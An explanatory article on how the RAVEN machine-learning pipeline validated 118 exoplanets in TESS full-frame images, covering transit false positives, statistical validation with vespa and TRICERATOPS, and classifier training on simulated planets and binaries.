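# RAVEN and the 118 exoplanets validated in TESS data

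## What was announced, and how TESS finds planets

An exoplanet is a planet that orbits a star other than the Sun. Astronomers have found most known exoplanets through transits, in which a planet passes in front of its star and blocks a little of the starlight, so the star dims slightly once every orbit. NASA's Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite (TESS) has recorded the brightness of stars across nearly the whole sky since 2018, and its public archive holds these records for millions of stars. RAVEN (RAnking and Validation of ExoplaNets) is software that searches the records for dips and uses machine learning to estimate how likely it is that a planet caused each one. Astronomers at the University of Warwick lead the project.

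In March 2026, Lafarga, Armstrong and colleagues published the results of a search of more than 2.2 million stars. *Automatic search for transiting planets in TESS-SPOC FFIs with RAVEN* (2026) reported 118 newly validated planets. Of these, 87 were already on public lists of planet candidates and 31 had never been listed. The 118 are among the catalogue's 2,170 "vetted candidates", which RAVEN rated as probable planets. Over 1,000 of the vetted candidates are new. Most of the 2,170 fell short of the probability that validation requires.

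The search covered orbital periods from half a day to 16 days. Mercury takes 88 days to orbit the Sun, so every planet in the catalogue lies very close to its star by Solar System standards.

### Candidates, validated planets and confirmed planets

The 118 planets are validated, but many astronomers would not call them confirmed. The difference affects how confident we can be in the result. Piccinini, Di Maio and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of Ariel candidates orbiting K-M stars*, found that studies use these terms inconsistently, and set out definitions that match the usage here.

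A candidate is a transit-like signal that has passed basic checks but may still be caused by something other than a planet. The TESS project publishes its promising candidates as TESS Objects of Interest, and other teams can add theirs to a separate community list.

A validated planet is a candidate with a calculated false positive probability (the probability that something other than a planet caused the signal) below a set threshold, typically about 1%. The calculation relies mainly on measurements of the star's brightness over time and images of its surroundings, and it does not give the planet's mass.

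A confirmed planet, in the strict sense, has independent evidence, normally a measured mass. The usual method is radial velocity. A planet's gravity pulls its star around in a small orbit, and as the star moves towards and away from Earth, the wavelengths of its light shift. The size of the shift gives the mass of the orbiting body. *The Kepler Follow-up Observation Program* (Gautier, Batalha and colleagues, 2010), which planned the follow-up for NASA's earlier planet-hunting telescope, Kepler, called an orbit measured this way and consistent with the timing of the transits the "current gold standard". According to the paper, measurements good to about 300 metres per second are enough to reveal that the orbiting body is really a star, but measuring a planet's mass takes a precision of 1 to 10 metres per second.

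That precision is hard to achieve, and it may be impossible for faint stars or small planets. Gautier and colleagues judged it impractical or impossible for most of Kepler's targets, which were fainter than about magnitude 13.5. The RAVEN sample extends to magnitude 14, so the masses of some of its planets will also be hard to measure. Astronomers use validation largely because they find candidates faster than they can measure their masses.

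Many authors and catalogues use "confirmed" for both kinds of planet. *Uniform Metallicity Measurements of M Dwarf Planet Hosts Support Metallicity-Dependent Sub-Neptune Formation* (2026) is a typical example. Of the 51 "confirmed" planets in this study of small red stars, 36 rest on statistical validation, three on a comparison of the transit in different colours, and 12 on radial velocities. Lafarga and colleagues instead write "validate" throughout their paper, and advise other astronomers not to treat validated planets, whatever the method, like planets of known mass. When they published, none of the 31 new planets had any follow-up observations.

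### What a transit measures

Seen from Earth, a star is a bright disc too small to resolve, and a planet in transit is a dark disc in front of it. The fraction of light that the planet blocks is therefore roughly the ratio of the two areas, and since the area of a disc grows with the square of its radius,

depth of the dip = (planet radius ÷ star radius)²

The Sun's radius is about 109 times the Earth's, so a planet of 4 Earth radii, about the size of Neptune, covers (4 ÷ 109)² of a Sun-sized star and dims it by 0.13%. Sullivan, Winn and colleagues (2015) used this figure in *The Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite* when they simulated what TESS would find. A planet the size of Jupiter dims such a star by about 1%, and one the size of the Earth by less than 0.01%. Small planets are much easier to detect around small stars. In the same simulation, a planet of 3 Earth radii dims a red dwarf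 with 0.155 times the Sun's radius by 3.1%.

Astronomers use the formula to calculate the planet's radius from the measured depth and the star's radius, which they get from other observations. Any error in the star's radius causes a proportional error in the planet's radius, which is one reason the RAVEN team kept to stars that the European satellite Gaia had measured well. Even so, they allowed an uncertainty of 6% in each star's radius.

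The interval between dips gives the orbital period, so at least two transits are needed to measure it. The dips do not show the object's mass. This is a limitation for large objects, because a giant planet, a brown dwarf (a body between planets and stars in mass) and a very small star can all be about the size of Jupiter and so block about the same amount of light.

### How TESS observes

NASA launched TESS in April 2018. The satellite carries four cameras, each with an opening about 10 centimetres wide, which together cover a strip of sky 24 degrees by 96. TESS observes one such strip, called a sector, for 27.4 days, or two orbits of the Earth, and then turns to the next. The original plan was to cover most of the sky in 26 sectors over two years, and NASA has since extended the mission three times. The sectors overlap towards the ecliptic poles, the two points on the sky at right angles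 to the plane of the Earth's orbit, so TESS can follow stars there almost continuously for a year, far longer than it observes most stars.

This schedule favours planets with short orbits. In a single sector, a planet with a three-day period can transit nine times, one with a 16-day period will transit once or twice, and one with an orbit like the Earth's will most likely not transit at all. Lafarga and colleagues limited their search to periods of up to 16 days because longer ones would need several sectors, and because the instrument is likely to produce different kinds of false signal at those longer periods.

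The cameras take an image every two seconds, far more than the satellite can store and transmit, so TESS adds the images together on board. It keeps small cut-outs around selected target stars at two-minute intervals. It also sends down full-frame images, which show everything in the field of view but at longer intervals: 30 minutes in the first two years, 10 minutes in the next two, and 200 seconds since then. RAVEN uses the full-frame images from the first four years, Sectors 1 to 55, which allowed it to search more than two million stars, compared with the roughly 200,000 that the mission's planners had expected to select as targets. However, averaging 30 minutes of light in each image makes a transit that lasts less than an hour look longer and shallower than it really is.

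The 118 planets add substantially to what TESS had produced. When Lafarga and colleagues made their comparison in August 2025, the mission had over 7,000 candidates and almost 700 confirmed or validated planets. A year later the planet count had risen to 929, according to *Assessing PLATO's Discovery Potential across Different Observing Strategies* (2026). It passed 1,000 in October 2026, when NASA's exoplanet archive added 70 new planets in one week, according to *(More Than) One Thousand TESS Planets!* from IPAC, an astronomy data centre at Caltech.

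### How an eclipsing binary imitates a planet

Many stars come in pairs. If a pair's orbit is edge-on to Earth, each star regularly passes in front of the other, so the pair, called an eclipsing binary, also dims at regular intervals. On its own, an eclipsing binary usually dims far too much for a planet to be the cause. For example, when one of two identical stars completely covers the other, their combined light drops by half.

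An eclipsing binary can mimic a planet when its light mixes with that of a brighter star. Suppose a faint binary supplies 1% of the light that the telescope records, and a brighter star supplies the other 99%. If the binary dims by 10% during an eclipse, the total light falls by 0.1%. An astronomer who attributes that dip to the bright star, and takes the star to be the size of the Sun, will infer a nonexistent planet of about 3.5 Earth radii. If the binary dims by 50% instead, it can reproduce the 0.13% dip of a Neptune-sized planet while supplying only about one four-hundredth of the total light.

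TESS is especially prone to this kind of mixing. Its small cameras cover a huge area, so each pixel covers a patch of sky 21 arcseconds on a side. That is about 28 times the area of a Kepler pixel, according to *Assessing the Impact of High-Resolution Imaging on Statistical Validation* (Collier, Giacalone and Ciardi, 2026). A patch that size often contains several stars, and the brightness measurement for one star usually uses more than one pixel. Ground-based surveys have had the same problem for years. *The KELT Follow-Up Network and Transit False Positive Catalog* (2018), which lists false detections from one such survey, identifies binaries blended with other, typically brighter, stars as among the most common causes.

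Sullivan and colleagues calculated that TESS can detect planets smaller than Neptune around Sun-like stars only out to about 1,000 light-years, whereas binary eclipses are deep enough to detect across the Milky Way. False signals can therefore come from binaries anywhere in the enormous volume of space behind each nearby star, especially towards the crowded plane of the Galaxy.

### The main kinds of false positive

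A false positive is a transit-like signal that does not come from a planet crossing the target star. Before TESS launched, Sullivan and colleagues used a simulation to estimate that it would detect about 1,700 planets and 1,100 false positives from eclipsing binaries among 200,000 target stars. They thought the binary count could be off by as much as 80% in parts of the sky near the galactic plane. The estimate still gives a fair idea of the proportions.

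In about 250 of the simulated cases, the target itself is an eclipsing binary. As seen from Earth, one star covers only the edge of the other, so the eclipse is shallow even without light from other stars diluting it. A full eclipse can also look like a transit if the companion is a brown dwarf or a very small star. Radial velocity measurements easily reveal these cases because the companion is much more massive than a planet.

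Another 443 are background binaries, unrelated pairs that lie almost exactly behind the target and are usually much farther away. The remaining 410 are binaries in triple or quadruple systems, where gravity binds the eclipsing pair to the brighter star whose light dilutes the eclipses. They can appear so close together on the sky that ordinary images show only one star.

The signal can also come from another catalogued star, close enough to the target for its light to spill into the measurement. That neighbour may be an eclipsing binary or have a planet of its own. If it has a planet, the planet is real but orbits the neighbour, not the target, and the formula gives it the wrong size. Sullivan and colleagues expected this to be rare for planets of background stars, with about one case among the target stars and some 70 in the full-frame images.

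A milder version of the error affects planets that do orbit the target. Extra light from a neighbouring star makes their transits shallower, so the planets look smaller than they are. In the simulation, this effect was strong enough for 12% of detected planets that an astronomer would underestimate their radius by more than 10%. Sullivan and colleagues did not count these as false positives, since the planets are real.

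Finally, there may be no eclipse or transit. Stars vary in brightness by themselves, and the spacecraft adds patterns to the data, for example when it fires its thrusters to shed momentum from the wheels that keep it pointed. In the raw output of the RAVEN search, signals cluster at periods of around 14 days, close to half the length of a sector, and the team attributes most of these to the instrument. The RAVEN team counts such cases as false positives, while Piccinini and colleagues put them in a separate category called false alarms.

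Some binaries can be identified in the TESS data. The two stars usually differ, so their eclipses alternate between deeper and shallower, unlike a planet's transits. A binary may also show a second, weaker eclipse between the main ones, or the centre of the recorded light may shift during the dip because a star other than the target is fading. A signal should pass basic checks for these signs before it becomes a candidate, but many binaries get through. When Collier and colleagues tested 584 signals already on the official TESS list of planet candidates, 70 had alternating depths that pointed to a binary and another 18 had a second eclipse.

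Passing these checks does not prove that a signal comes from a planet either. In *The contribution of secondary eclipses as astrophysical false positives*, Santerne, Fressin and colleagues (2013) showed that some binaries on elongated, slightly tilted orbits produce only one of the two eclipses, so there is no second eclipse to compare with the first. Dilution can also hide a second eclipse. If the faint binary in the example above has a second eclipse that removes 1% of its light, the telescope records a dip of 0.01%, below the 0.02 to 0.03% at which Lafarga and colleagues consider RAVEN reliable.

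## How a planet is validated by probability

Before Kepler, astronomers accepted a transiting planet only after measuring its mass with radial velocities, which was impractical for most of Kepler's thousands of candidates. In some systems with several planets, astronomers could instead use the slightly early or late transits caused by the planets' pull on one another, but most candidates had neither kind of evidence.

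To validate a planet, astronomers list all the other possible causes of the dip and calculate whether their combined probability is low enough to dismiss them.

BLENDER was the first program to do this for Kepler. It simulated the light of many blended binaries and discarded those that fitted the measurements clearly worse than a planet did. Astronomers used images, spectra and colours of the star to rule out more of them, then compared how common the remaining binaries should be with how common planets are. Lissauer, Marcy and colleagues (2012) report in *Almost All of Kepler's Multiple Planet Candidates are Planets* that three of the first sixteen Kepler planets were validated this way. In each case, a planet was at least 100 times as probable as a false positive.

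BLENDER required a lot of manual work and computing time for each candidate. A later program, PASTIS, calculates the odds more rigorously and can include radial velocities, but it is also slow, so neither was practical for thousands of candidates.

### The formula

Morton, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *False Positive Probabilities for All Kepler Objects of Interest*, applied a faster, fully automatic program, vespa, to the whole Kepler catalogue. It compares a fixed list of explanations for each dip, using Bayes' theorem:

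probability of an explanation = (its prior × its likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all explanations)

The prior is how probable an explanation is before anyone examines the shape of the dip. It depends on factors such as how common planets and close binaries are, how many background stars lie in the target star's direction, and how often an orbit is edge-on to Earth. The likelihood measures how well the shape of the dip matches what the explanation predicts. Adding up the resulting probabilities of the explanations that do not involve a planet gives the false positive probability (FPP).

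Suppose the prior times the likelihood is 0.05 for a planet and 0.0002 for each of two false positives, a background binary and a binary bound to the target star. The three values sum to 0.0504, and the false positives contribute 0.0004 of that. The false positive probability (FPP) is therefore 0.0004 ÷ 0.0504, or about 0.8%, and the candidate passes a 1% threshold. If both false positive terms doubled, the FPP would be 0.0008 ÷ 0.0508, or about 1.6%, and the candidate would fail.

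Halving the planet's term instead would have had the same effect, because only the ratio matters. To pass a 1% threshold, a planet has to be at least 99 times as probable as all the listed false positives combined. A candidate that is very probably a planet can therefore still fail because of a modest change in the assumptions.

### How vespa works

Much of the evidence that distinguishes a planet from a pair of eclipsing stars is in the shape of the dip. A small planet moves fully onto the star's disc soon after it reaches the edge, so the light drops steeply and then stays nearly level. When two stars of similar size eclipse each other, the light usually falls and rises more gradually, and the dip can look like a V. The software vespa simplifies every dip to a trapezoid described by three numbers: depth, duration and the steepness of the sides.

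1. vespa fits a trapezoid to the observed dip and finds the range of depths, durations and slopes that the data allow.
2. It simulates a large population of systems for each explanation, using what astronomers know about the target star. The explanations are a planet crossing the target, a target that is itself an eclipsing binary, a binary in a triple system with the target, and an unrelated binary along the same line of sight. It also simulates each kind of binary with twice the measured period, because a binary with two equally deep eclipses looks like a planet that orbits twice as fast.
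3. It fits a trapezoid to every simulated eclipse.
4. It works out the prior and the likelihood of each explanation, leaving out simulated systems that observations exclude, such as binaries with a second eclipse deep enough for Kepler to have detected. The likelihood is high if many of the remaining systems have trapezoids like the observed one.
5. It puts the priors and likelihoods into the formula.

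This takes about half an hour per object on a single processor core, so a 200-core cluster could process the catalogue in roughly a day. vespa produced an FPP for 7,056 Kepler objects of interest, which include known false positives as well as candidates. Morton and colleagues found that 1,935 had a reliable FPP below 1%. They newly validated 1,284 of these, more than doubling the number of accepted Kepler planets. Another 428 candidates had an FPP above 90% and were probably not planets.

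The vespa software assumes that the signal comes from the target or from something too close to it to distinguish. Morton and colleagues therefore treated its result as reliable only if a separate analysis of the Kepler images gave a probability above 99% that the target was the source. The signal also had to be strong and to have passed Kepler's other tests. Only 2,857 objects met these conditions. Their average false positive probability was about 7% for candidates smaller than 4 Earth radii, but 84% for those above 15 Earth radii, many of which are probably stars.

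Morton and colleagues acknowledged that the 1% threshold is arbitrary and chose it because earlier studies had used it. If the calculated probabilities are right, fewer than 20 of the 1,935 candidates that met it should be false positives.

### What TRICERATOPS adds for TESS

Kepler's pixels are small enough that vespa's assumption of at most one unseen star beside the target was reasonable. TESS's pixels are much larger, which makes the assumption unsafe. Giacalone, Dressing and colleagues therefore built TRICERATOPS, a program that examines each known neighbour of the target (*Vetting of 384 TESS Objects of Interest with TRICERATOPS*, 2020). It relies on the Gaia satellite, which consistently separates stars more than 2.2 arcseconds apart, about a tenth of the width of a TESS pixel, so most stars that share a pixel with the target are already catalogued.

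TRICERATOPS calculates what share of the measured light comes from each catalogued star within ten pixels of the target. It then divides the depth of the observed dip by that share to find how much the star would have to dim to cause it. A neighbour that supplies 0.05% of the light would have to dim by 200% to cause a dip of 0.1%, which is impossible, so the program rules it out.

The program tests 15 explanations for the target. Three assume no unseen star, six assume an unseen companion bound to the target, and six assume an unrelated star hidden along the same line of sight. It tests three more for each neighbour that is bright enough: a planet, an eclipsing binary, and an eclipsing binary with twice the measured period. It uses physical models of transits and eclipses instead of trapezoids, and tries a million random combinations of properties for each explanation. Because the draws are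 random, the answer varies slightly between runs, so Collier and colleagues follow the original method and average 20 runs per candidate.

The program calculates two probabilities. The false positive probability (FPP) is the chance that the signal comes from anything other than a planet crossing the target star. The nearby false positive probability (NFPP) is the chance that it comes from one of the catalogued neighbouring stars. To be validated, a candidate needs an FPP below 0.015 and an NFPP below 0.001.

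Giacalone and colleagues chose these limits by running the program on 68 TESS candidates that other observations had already classified, 28 as planets and 40 as false positives. A few signals from neighbouring stars received a low FPP, so the team added the separate limit on the NFPP. They call a candidate with an FPP below 0.5 a "likely planet" if it meets the same NFPP limit. Of 384 unclassified candidates, 12 qualified for validation, 125 were likely planets, and 52 were probably signals from neighbouring stars.

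Two examples show how the calculation works. TOI 529.01 appeared to be a planet crossing a faint red dwarf. Two neighbours were bright enough to have caused the dip, so TRICERATOPS weighed 21 explanations in all. It gave a 94% probability that one neighbour was an eclipsing binary with twice the reported period, and other observations confirmed that this neighbour was the source. TOI 465.01 was already a confirmed planet, and no neighbour was bright enough to have caused its dip. Yet its FPP was 33%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the planet orbited an unseen companion of the target. A sharper image showed no companion but reduced the FPP only to 19%. A failure to validate a candidate is therefore only weak evidence that it is not a planet.

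Such images limit how bright a hidden star could be at each distance from the target, which makes every explanation that requires a hidden star less probable. Measurements in several colours can also help, because the two stars of a binary usually differ in colour from each other or from the target. The depth of a blended eclipse therefore tends to change with wavelength, while the depth of a planet's transit stays nearly the same. *Validation of TESS Planet Candidates with Multi-Color Transit Photometry and TRICERATOPS+* (2025) presents a version of the program that uses this information.

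TRICERATOPS has largely replaced vespa, which its developers no longer maintain. *Identification of the Top TESS Objects of Interest for Atmospheric Characterization* (2023) used both programs as a check on each other but gave more weight to TRICERATOPS when their results differed.

The program needs frequent measurements to work well, because the shape of a short dip is hard to make out from a few points. When Giacalone and colleagues repeated their test with images taken every 30 minutes, the likely-planet category contained 18 planets and two false positives, and they found no limits strict enough for safe validation. The same problem affects the data RAVEN uses from the first two years of TESS.

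### Several signals on one star

A transit-like signal is much more likely to be a planet if its star shows at least one other such signal, as Lissauer and colleagues argued. Planets often come in systems with similarly tilted orbits, so a star with one transiting planet has a good chance of showing another. False positives should be scattered among stars almost at random, so two should rarely fall on the same star.

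Their sample had 1,199 candidates among 160,171 stars. Suppose that half of the candidates, about 600, were false. The expected number of stars with two false positives would be

600² ÷ (2 × 160,171) ≈ 1.1

By similar reasoning, about 2.2 stars would have one false positive and one planet, bringing the total to about 4.5 false positives in two-candidate systems. Kepler had found 115 such systems, with 230 candidates, so only 2% of those candidates would be false even if half of all candidates were. If 10% of all candidates were false, the figure would be 0.4%.

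Consistent with this, the census in *A First Comparison of Kepler Planet Candidates in Single and Multiple Systems* (2011) includes 498 false positives, 486 of them on stars with only one signal.

Lissauer and colleagues turned the argument into a correction that astronomers can apply to a single candidate. If P₁ is the probability that it is a planet when judged alone, the probability when the star has one other candidate is approximately

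P₂ = 25P₁ ÷ (25P₁ + 1 − P₁)

The factor of 25 corresponds to the drop from 50% false positives to 2%. For stars with three or more candidates, the factor is 50. The candidate in the worked example that failed with an FPP of 1.6% would have one of about 0.06% if its star had a second candidate.

False positives are not spread entirely at random, because background binaries are more common near the plane of the Galaxy and more troublesome for faint target stars. The signals may also come from real planets that do not all orbit the same star. KOI-284 had three candidates, two with periods of 6.18 and 6.42 days. Planets that close together would quickly disrupt each other's orbits if they circled one star. Images showed two nearly identical stars less than an arcsecond apart, so each star probably has one of the two planets.

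Because of these complications, Lissauer and colleagues validated only one multiple system, the five-planet Kepler-33, after checking its images and light curve individually. Later work refined the argument and validated 851 planets with it, by Collier and colleagues' count. *Validation of Kepler's Multiple Planet Candidates. II* (2014) gives an expected total of only 2.1 false positives, even on the pessimistic assumption that 10% of Kepler's single candidates are false.

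Neither vespa nor TRICERATOPS takes the other signals into account, according to *The Discovery of a Planetary Companion Interior to Hot Jupiter WASP-132 b* (2022), so astronomers have to apply the correction separately. The size of the correction depends on the survey. In *Scaling K2. V. Statistical Validation of 60 New Exoplanets* (2022), Christiansen, Bhure and colleagues used vespa to validate planets from Kepler's second mission, K2, and recalculated the correction for each patch of sky that the telescope had observed. They took the fraction of stars with candidates that had more than one candidate, and divided it by the fraction of all observed stars that had at least one.

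### Where the calculation can go wrong

The formula compares only the explanations on the list, and their probabilities always add up to 100%. If the true cause is missing, a planet can get a high probability just because the other listed explanations are worse. In the worked example, adding an overlooked explanation with a term of 0.0005 would raise the FPP from 0.8% to 1.8%.

Morton and colleagues tried to guard against this by adding two artificial explanations, for dips that are too long or too steep-sided to match any simulated planet. They gave each a prior of 0.00005, assuming that about ten such dips might exist among Kepler's 200,000 stars. They also added 0.06% to every FPP to allow for light from distant binaries that the other checks had missed.

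Neither program's list includes noise or changes in the star itself, so astronomers have to rule them out beforehand, which is hardest for weak signals. In tests by Giacalone and colleagues, false positives often received a low FPP when the signal was less than 15 times the noise. Piccinini and colleagues warn that the star's variability may also distort a real planet's transit enough for TRICERATOPS to rate the planet as only likely when it would otherwise have passed.

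vespa also left out planets that orbit an unseen companion of the target. Morton and colleagues did not regard these as false positives, since the planets are real, but the calculated sizes are then wrong. Suppose that the companion has half the target's radius and supplies 5% of the light. The planet's transit is then 20 times as deep as the observed dip, and the planet is about 2.2 times as large as it seems. TRICERATOPS counts this case as a false positive. When Giacalone and colleagues removed it from the calculation, the two programs agreed more closely, so much of TRICERATOPS's greater caution comes from a difference in what counts as a mistake.

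Morton and colleagues checked vespa's results against a survey that measured the radial velocities of large Kepler candidates. Vespa separated planets from eclipsing binaries well, with a median false positive probability (FPP) below 0.01% for 43 confirmed planets and 97% for 43 eclipsing binaries. However, three brown dwarfs also had low FPPs, because the calculation cannot distinguish them from giant planets of the same size. For this reason, Giacalone and colleagues tested TRICERATOPS only on objects smaller than 8 Earth radii and advised against using it to validate larger ones. Some statistically validated planets later proved to be stars.

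The priors are harder to check. Surveys suggest that, at periods under 50 days, planets are 10 to 100 times as common as stellar companions, and Giacalone and colleagues at first gave planets a corresponding advantage in TRICERATOPS. They removed it because it made the program accept known false positives in their tests. Such choices can easily decide whether a candidate passes. For example, a tenfold advantage for planets reduces a false positive probability of 10% to about 1.1%, which is low enough to pass in TRICERATOPS.

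The program's remaining priors make some planets harder to validate than others. For stars like the Sun, the assumed abundance of planets falls by a factor of 16 between 3 and 6 Earth radii. This drop reflects the findings of earlier surveys and should improve the result for typical planets, but a planet of an unusual size needs stronger evidence from the light curve.

These uncertainties matter most near the threshold. In *Validation and Physical Characterization of Seven TESS Exoplanets*, Escolà-Rodrigo (2026) obtained an FPP of 0.0137 for the candidate TOI-7721.01, below TRICERATOPS's limit of 0.015 but above the limit of 0.01 used with vespa. Neighbouring stars also added more light to its measurements than to those of the other six planets in the study, and Escolà-Rodrigo called the validation marginal. RAVEN also rates TOI-7721.01 as a probable planet.

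## How RAVEN tells planets from false positives

Programs like vespa and TRICERATOPS calculate how well a dip fits each explanation, using rules that astronomers wrote in advance. RAVEN instead uses classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples, in this case signals already marked "planet" or "false positive". A classifier finds which combinations of measurements go with each label, then gives each new signal a score between 0 and 1. RAVEN's approach originated with a classifier that researchers at Warwick built for Kepler data in 2020.

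### The 2020 Kepler classifier

By 2020, more than 30% of the roughly 4,000 known exoplanets had been validated, most of them with a program called vespa. A flaw in vespa could have affected every study that used the catalogue of known planets. In *Exoplanet Validation with Machine Learning* (2020), Armstrong, Gamper and Damoulas set out to provide an independent method.

The team began with 32,534 signals from Kepler's automatic search. Each came with 38 values describing the star, the dip and the results of routine checks. These included the depth and duration of the dip, any difference between alternate dips, the strength of any second eclipse, and the distance on the sky between the star and the source of the dimming. The main classifier also received the shape of the dip as a folded light curve. Software makes this curve by overlaying all the orbits so that the transits line up, then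 averaging the brightness in equal time bins. The team used 201 bins, covering a window seven times as long as the transit.

The training examples were signals that other astronomers had already classified: 2,274 planets, 3,100 false positives caused by other stars, and 2,959 false positives caused by noise, the instrument or the star's own variability. The team trained the classifiers on 80% of these, used 10% to choose the settings and kept 10% for a final test.

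The main classifier is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that compares a new signal with the training examples and gives similar signals similar probabilities. Armstrong and colleagues supported it with three other classifiers. The first was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements. The others were a variant of the random forest that chooses the questions more randomly and a small neural network. All three took as input a brief numerical summary of the dip's shape instead of the 201 bins.

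In the final test, 98.4% of the signals that the Gaussian process labelled as planets were planets (its precision), and it found 99.5% of the planets in the test (its recall). A much simpler linear method did almost as well, with a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 96.5%. Armstrong and colleagues had expected high scores, because the classifiers received much the same information that astronomers had used to assign the labels. Also, about half of the known Kepler planets had been validated using vespa. The scores therefore partly measure how well the classifiers reproduced earlier judgements, some of which may be wrong.

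Validation also requires the scores to be well calibrated, so that, for example, 99% of the signals with a score of 0.99 are planets. Checking this to within 1% takes about 10,000 planets, because a count of N typically varies by √N, and √10,000 is 1% of 10,000. Kepler had supplied fewer than 2,300. The team therefore created 10,000 artificial planets and 10,000 artificial false positives by interpolating between similar real signals, and used them to calibrate the three supporting classifiers. The Gaussian process classifier didn't need this step because it produces probabilities by design. The extra examples reduced the random error, but any bias in the original labels remained.

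### Disagreements with vespa

Even with the dividing line at 50%, the Gaussian process and vespa classified only 73% of Kepler's candidates the same way. In 31 cases, the Gaussian process gave at least a 99% chance that the signal was a planet, while vespa gave at least a 99% chance that it was not. Of these, 24 were confirmed planets. In another 399 cases, vespa's false positive probability was low enough for validation, but the Gaussian process gave at most a 1% chance of a planet. Kepler's catalogue listed 375 of them as false positives, and some were obvious stellar eclipses.

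This comparison is somewhat unfair to vespa, because Morton and colleagues relied on its result only for signals that had passed Kepler's other tests, which would probably have excluded many of the 375. Even so, Armstrong and colleagues could not find a common cause for vespa's errors.

The team set strict conditions for new planets. All four classifiers had to give a probability above 99%, the signal had to be strong, and there could be no sign of a companion star that might have caused it. The team also excluded signals unlike anything in the training set, since a classifier's score means little for those. Among candidates not yet validated, 83 passed. The team then reran vespa on all 83 with updated measurements of the stars, and announced as new planets only the 50 for which vespa's results agreed with the classifiers'.

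The other 33 remained candidates, although the team had found its own method more reliable in most of the extreme disagreements. Armstrong and colleagues strongly advised against validating planets with any single method, including their own, especially when validating many at once, because a hidden bias could then distort the whole catalogue. They made an exception for programs like PASTIS, which fit all the available data.

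### Combining a score with a prior

A classifier's score depends on the mix of examples in its training set. If half of them are planets, the score in effect assumes that a new signal is equally likely to be a planet or a false positive before anyone examines it. In reality the chances are rarely equal, so Armstrong and colleagues adjusted each score using the prior for a planet:

probability of a planet = (score × prior) ÷ (score × prior + (1 − score) × (1 − prior))

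Suppose the score is 0.99 and the prior is 20%. The probability is then

(0.99 × 0.2) ÷ (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) = 0.198 ÷ 0.206 ≈ 96%

The candidate misses a 99% threshold despite its score. Its probability would have stayed at 99% if the prior had been 50%, but with a prior of 20% it would need a score of about 0.9975 to pass.

For Kepler, the prior usually favours planets. The team estimated that 3.1% of Kepler's stars have a transiting planet that the telescope could detect, while 0.48% are eclipsing binaries with suitable orbits. When binaries in triple systems and planets that orbit an unseen companion are included, the team's figures imply a prior of about 67% for a dip that certainly comes from the target star. With that prior, a score of 0.99 would become a probability of 99.5%. The prior falls sharply if the dip may come from a different star.

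This prior averages over planets of all sizes and periods. The training examples determine how the score changes with size and period, so a classifier trained on a different population of planets can score the same signal differently.

The formula also assumes that the score and the prior come from separate evidence, as Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues (2021) explain in *ExoMiner*. In the 2020 system, the position of the dimming affected both. Armstrong and colleagues accepted this overlap because counting the evidence twice could only make a planet look less likely.

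### How RAVEN learns from simulated examples

RAVEN replaces the existing labels with simulated planets and false positives, as Armstrong and colleagues had planned. *Demographics of Close-In TESS Exoplanets Orbiting FGK Main-sequence Stars* (Cui, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAVEN works and uses it to measure how common planets are.

The simulation starts with about 1.2 million stars that TESS has observed. The team excluded stars with known planet candidates and those whose motion on the sky, measured by Gaia, suggested an unseen companion. A modified version of PASTIS then places an imaginary planet or binary in each system, gives the orbit a random size and tilt, and calculates the resulting dip.

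The software adds each simulated dip to the star's real TESS light curve, so the examples contain real noise, stellar variability and instrumental effects. The team discarded dips shallower than 0.03% and produced at least 30,000 examples of each type of system and more than 100,000 of most types.

RAVEN compares the planet explanation with seven others that involve real eclipses or transits. Five are kinds of eclipsing binary: the target itself, a pair bound to it, a background pair, a neighbouring star, and a pair bound to a neighbour. In the other two, a planet transits a star other than the target, either an unseen companion of the target or a neighbour. The team also simulated planets around hidden background stars, but fewer than 500 in a million attempts produced a usable transit, so they left this explanation out.

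An eighth comparison covers noise and stellar variability, which are hard to simulate, so its examples come from real data. The team ran the planet search on randomly chosen light curves, removed the known candidates, and took a random selection of the remaining signals as false positives. A few of these may be undiscovered planets, but the great majority are not. The 2020 training set included 2,200 Kepler signals chosen on the same reasoning.

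The team simulated two sets of planets, both covering periods of 0.5 to 16 days and radii of 1 to 16 times the Earth's. One set follows the proportions that earlier studies found with Kepler, so small planets greatly outnumber large ones. The other spreads the planets evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between 1 and 2 Earth radii as between 8 and 16. The team trained classifiers on each set so they could test how far their conclusions depend on the mix of planets they simulated.

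### From measurements to a decision

A search program first finds the signals that RAVEN assesses. The program smooths out slow changes in each star's brightness, looks for repeated box-shaped dips at many periods, and keeps up to five of the strongest signals for each star. Signals that are too weak, or whose depth varies too much between sectors, are discarded.

RAVEN then describes each remaining signal with a set of numbers. Some describe the star, such as its colour and distance, and others measure the depth and duration of the dip and how clearly it stands out from the noise. When the comparison involves a neighbouring star, RAVEN also uses the shares of the measured light that come from the target and from the neighbour. It summarises the shape of the dip by the signal's position on a self-organising map, a grid that places light curves with similar shapes close together.

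Each of the eight comparisons has its own two classifiers, 16 in all. One is a Gaussian process, as in the 2020 system. The other uses boosted decision trees, a series in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. The two methods make different kinds of error, so RAVEN averages their scores. This is less strict than the 2020 rule that every classifier had to pass the threshold. For example, scores of 0.99 and 0.83 average 0.91, which passes a threshold of 0.9 even though 0.83 does not.

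Cui and colleagues trained the classifiers on 80% of the examples and tested them on 10%. Precision was above 99% in every comparison. Recall was above 85% except in the comparisons with planets around a neighbouring star (78%) and planets around an unseen companion (80%). These cases are the hardest to distinguish from a planet around the target star because the dip is also a planet's transit, but the planet orbits a different star.

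The results show that the classifiers learned to separate the simulated systems. But the test examples came from the same simulations as the training examples, so the tests could not check whether those simulations match the real sky.

The team also gave each classifier equal numbers of planets and false positives, which makes the precision look better than it would be in a real survey. A classifier that accepts 850 out of 1,000 planets and 9 out of 1,000 false positives has a precision of 99%. If false positives were ten times as common as planets, it would accept about 90 of them for every 850 planets, and its precision would drop to 90%.

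RAVEN corrects for this by combining the scores with priors, much as the 2020 team did. Cui and colleagues found the scores calibrated well enough to treat as probabilities. The prior for each explanation reflects how common such systems are, how likely the search is to detect them, and how likely the dip is to come from the target's position.

RAVEN calculates a separate probability for each comparison. Cui and colleagues accepted a candidate only if every probability exceeded 90% and the signal was at least 10 times as strong as the noise. Validating an individual planet normally requires 99%, but they chose 90% because the scores are better calibrated above that level and a stricter limit would have left too few planets for their statistics.

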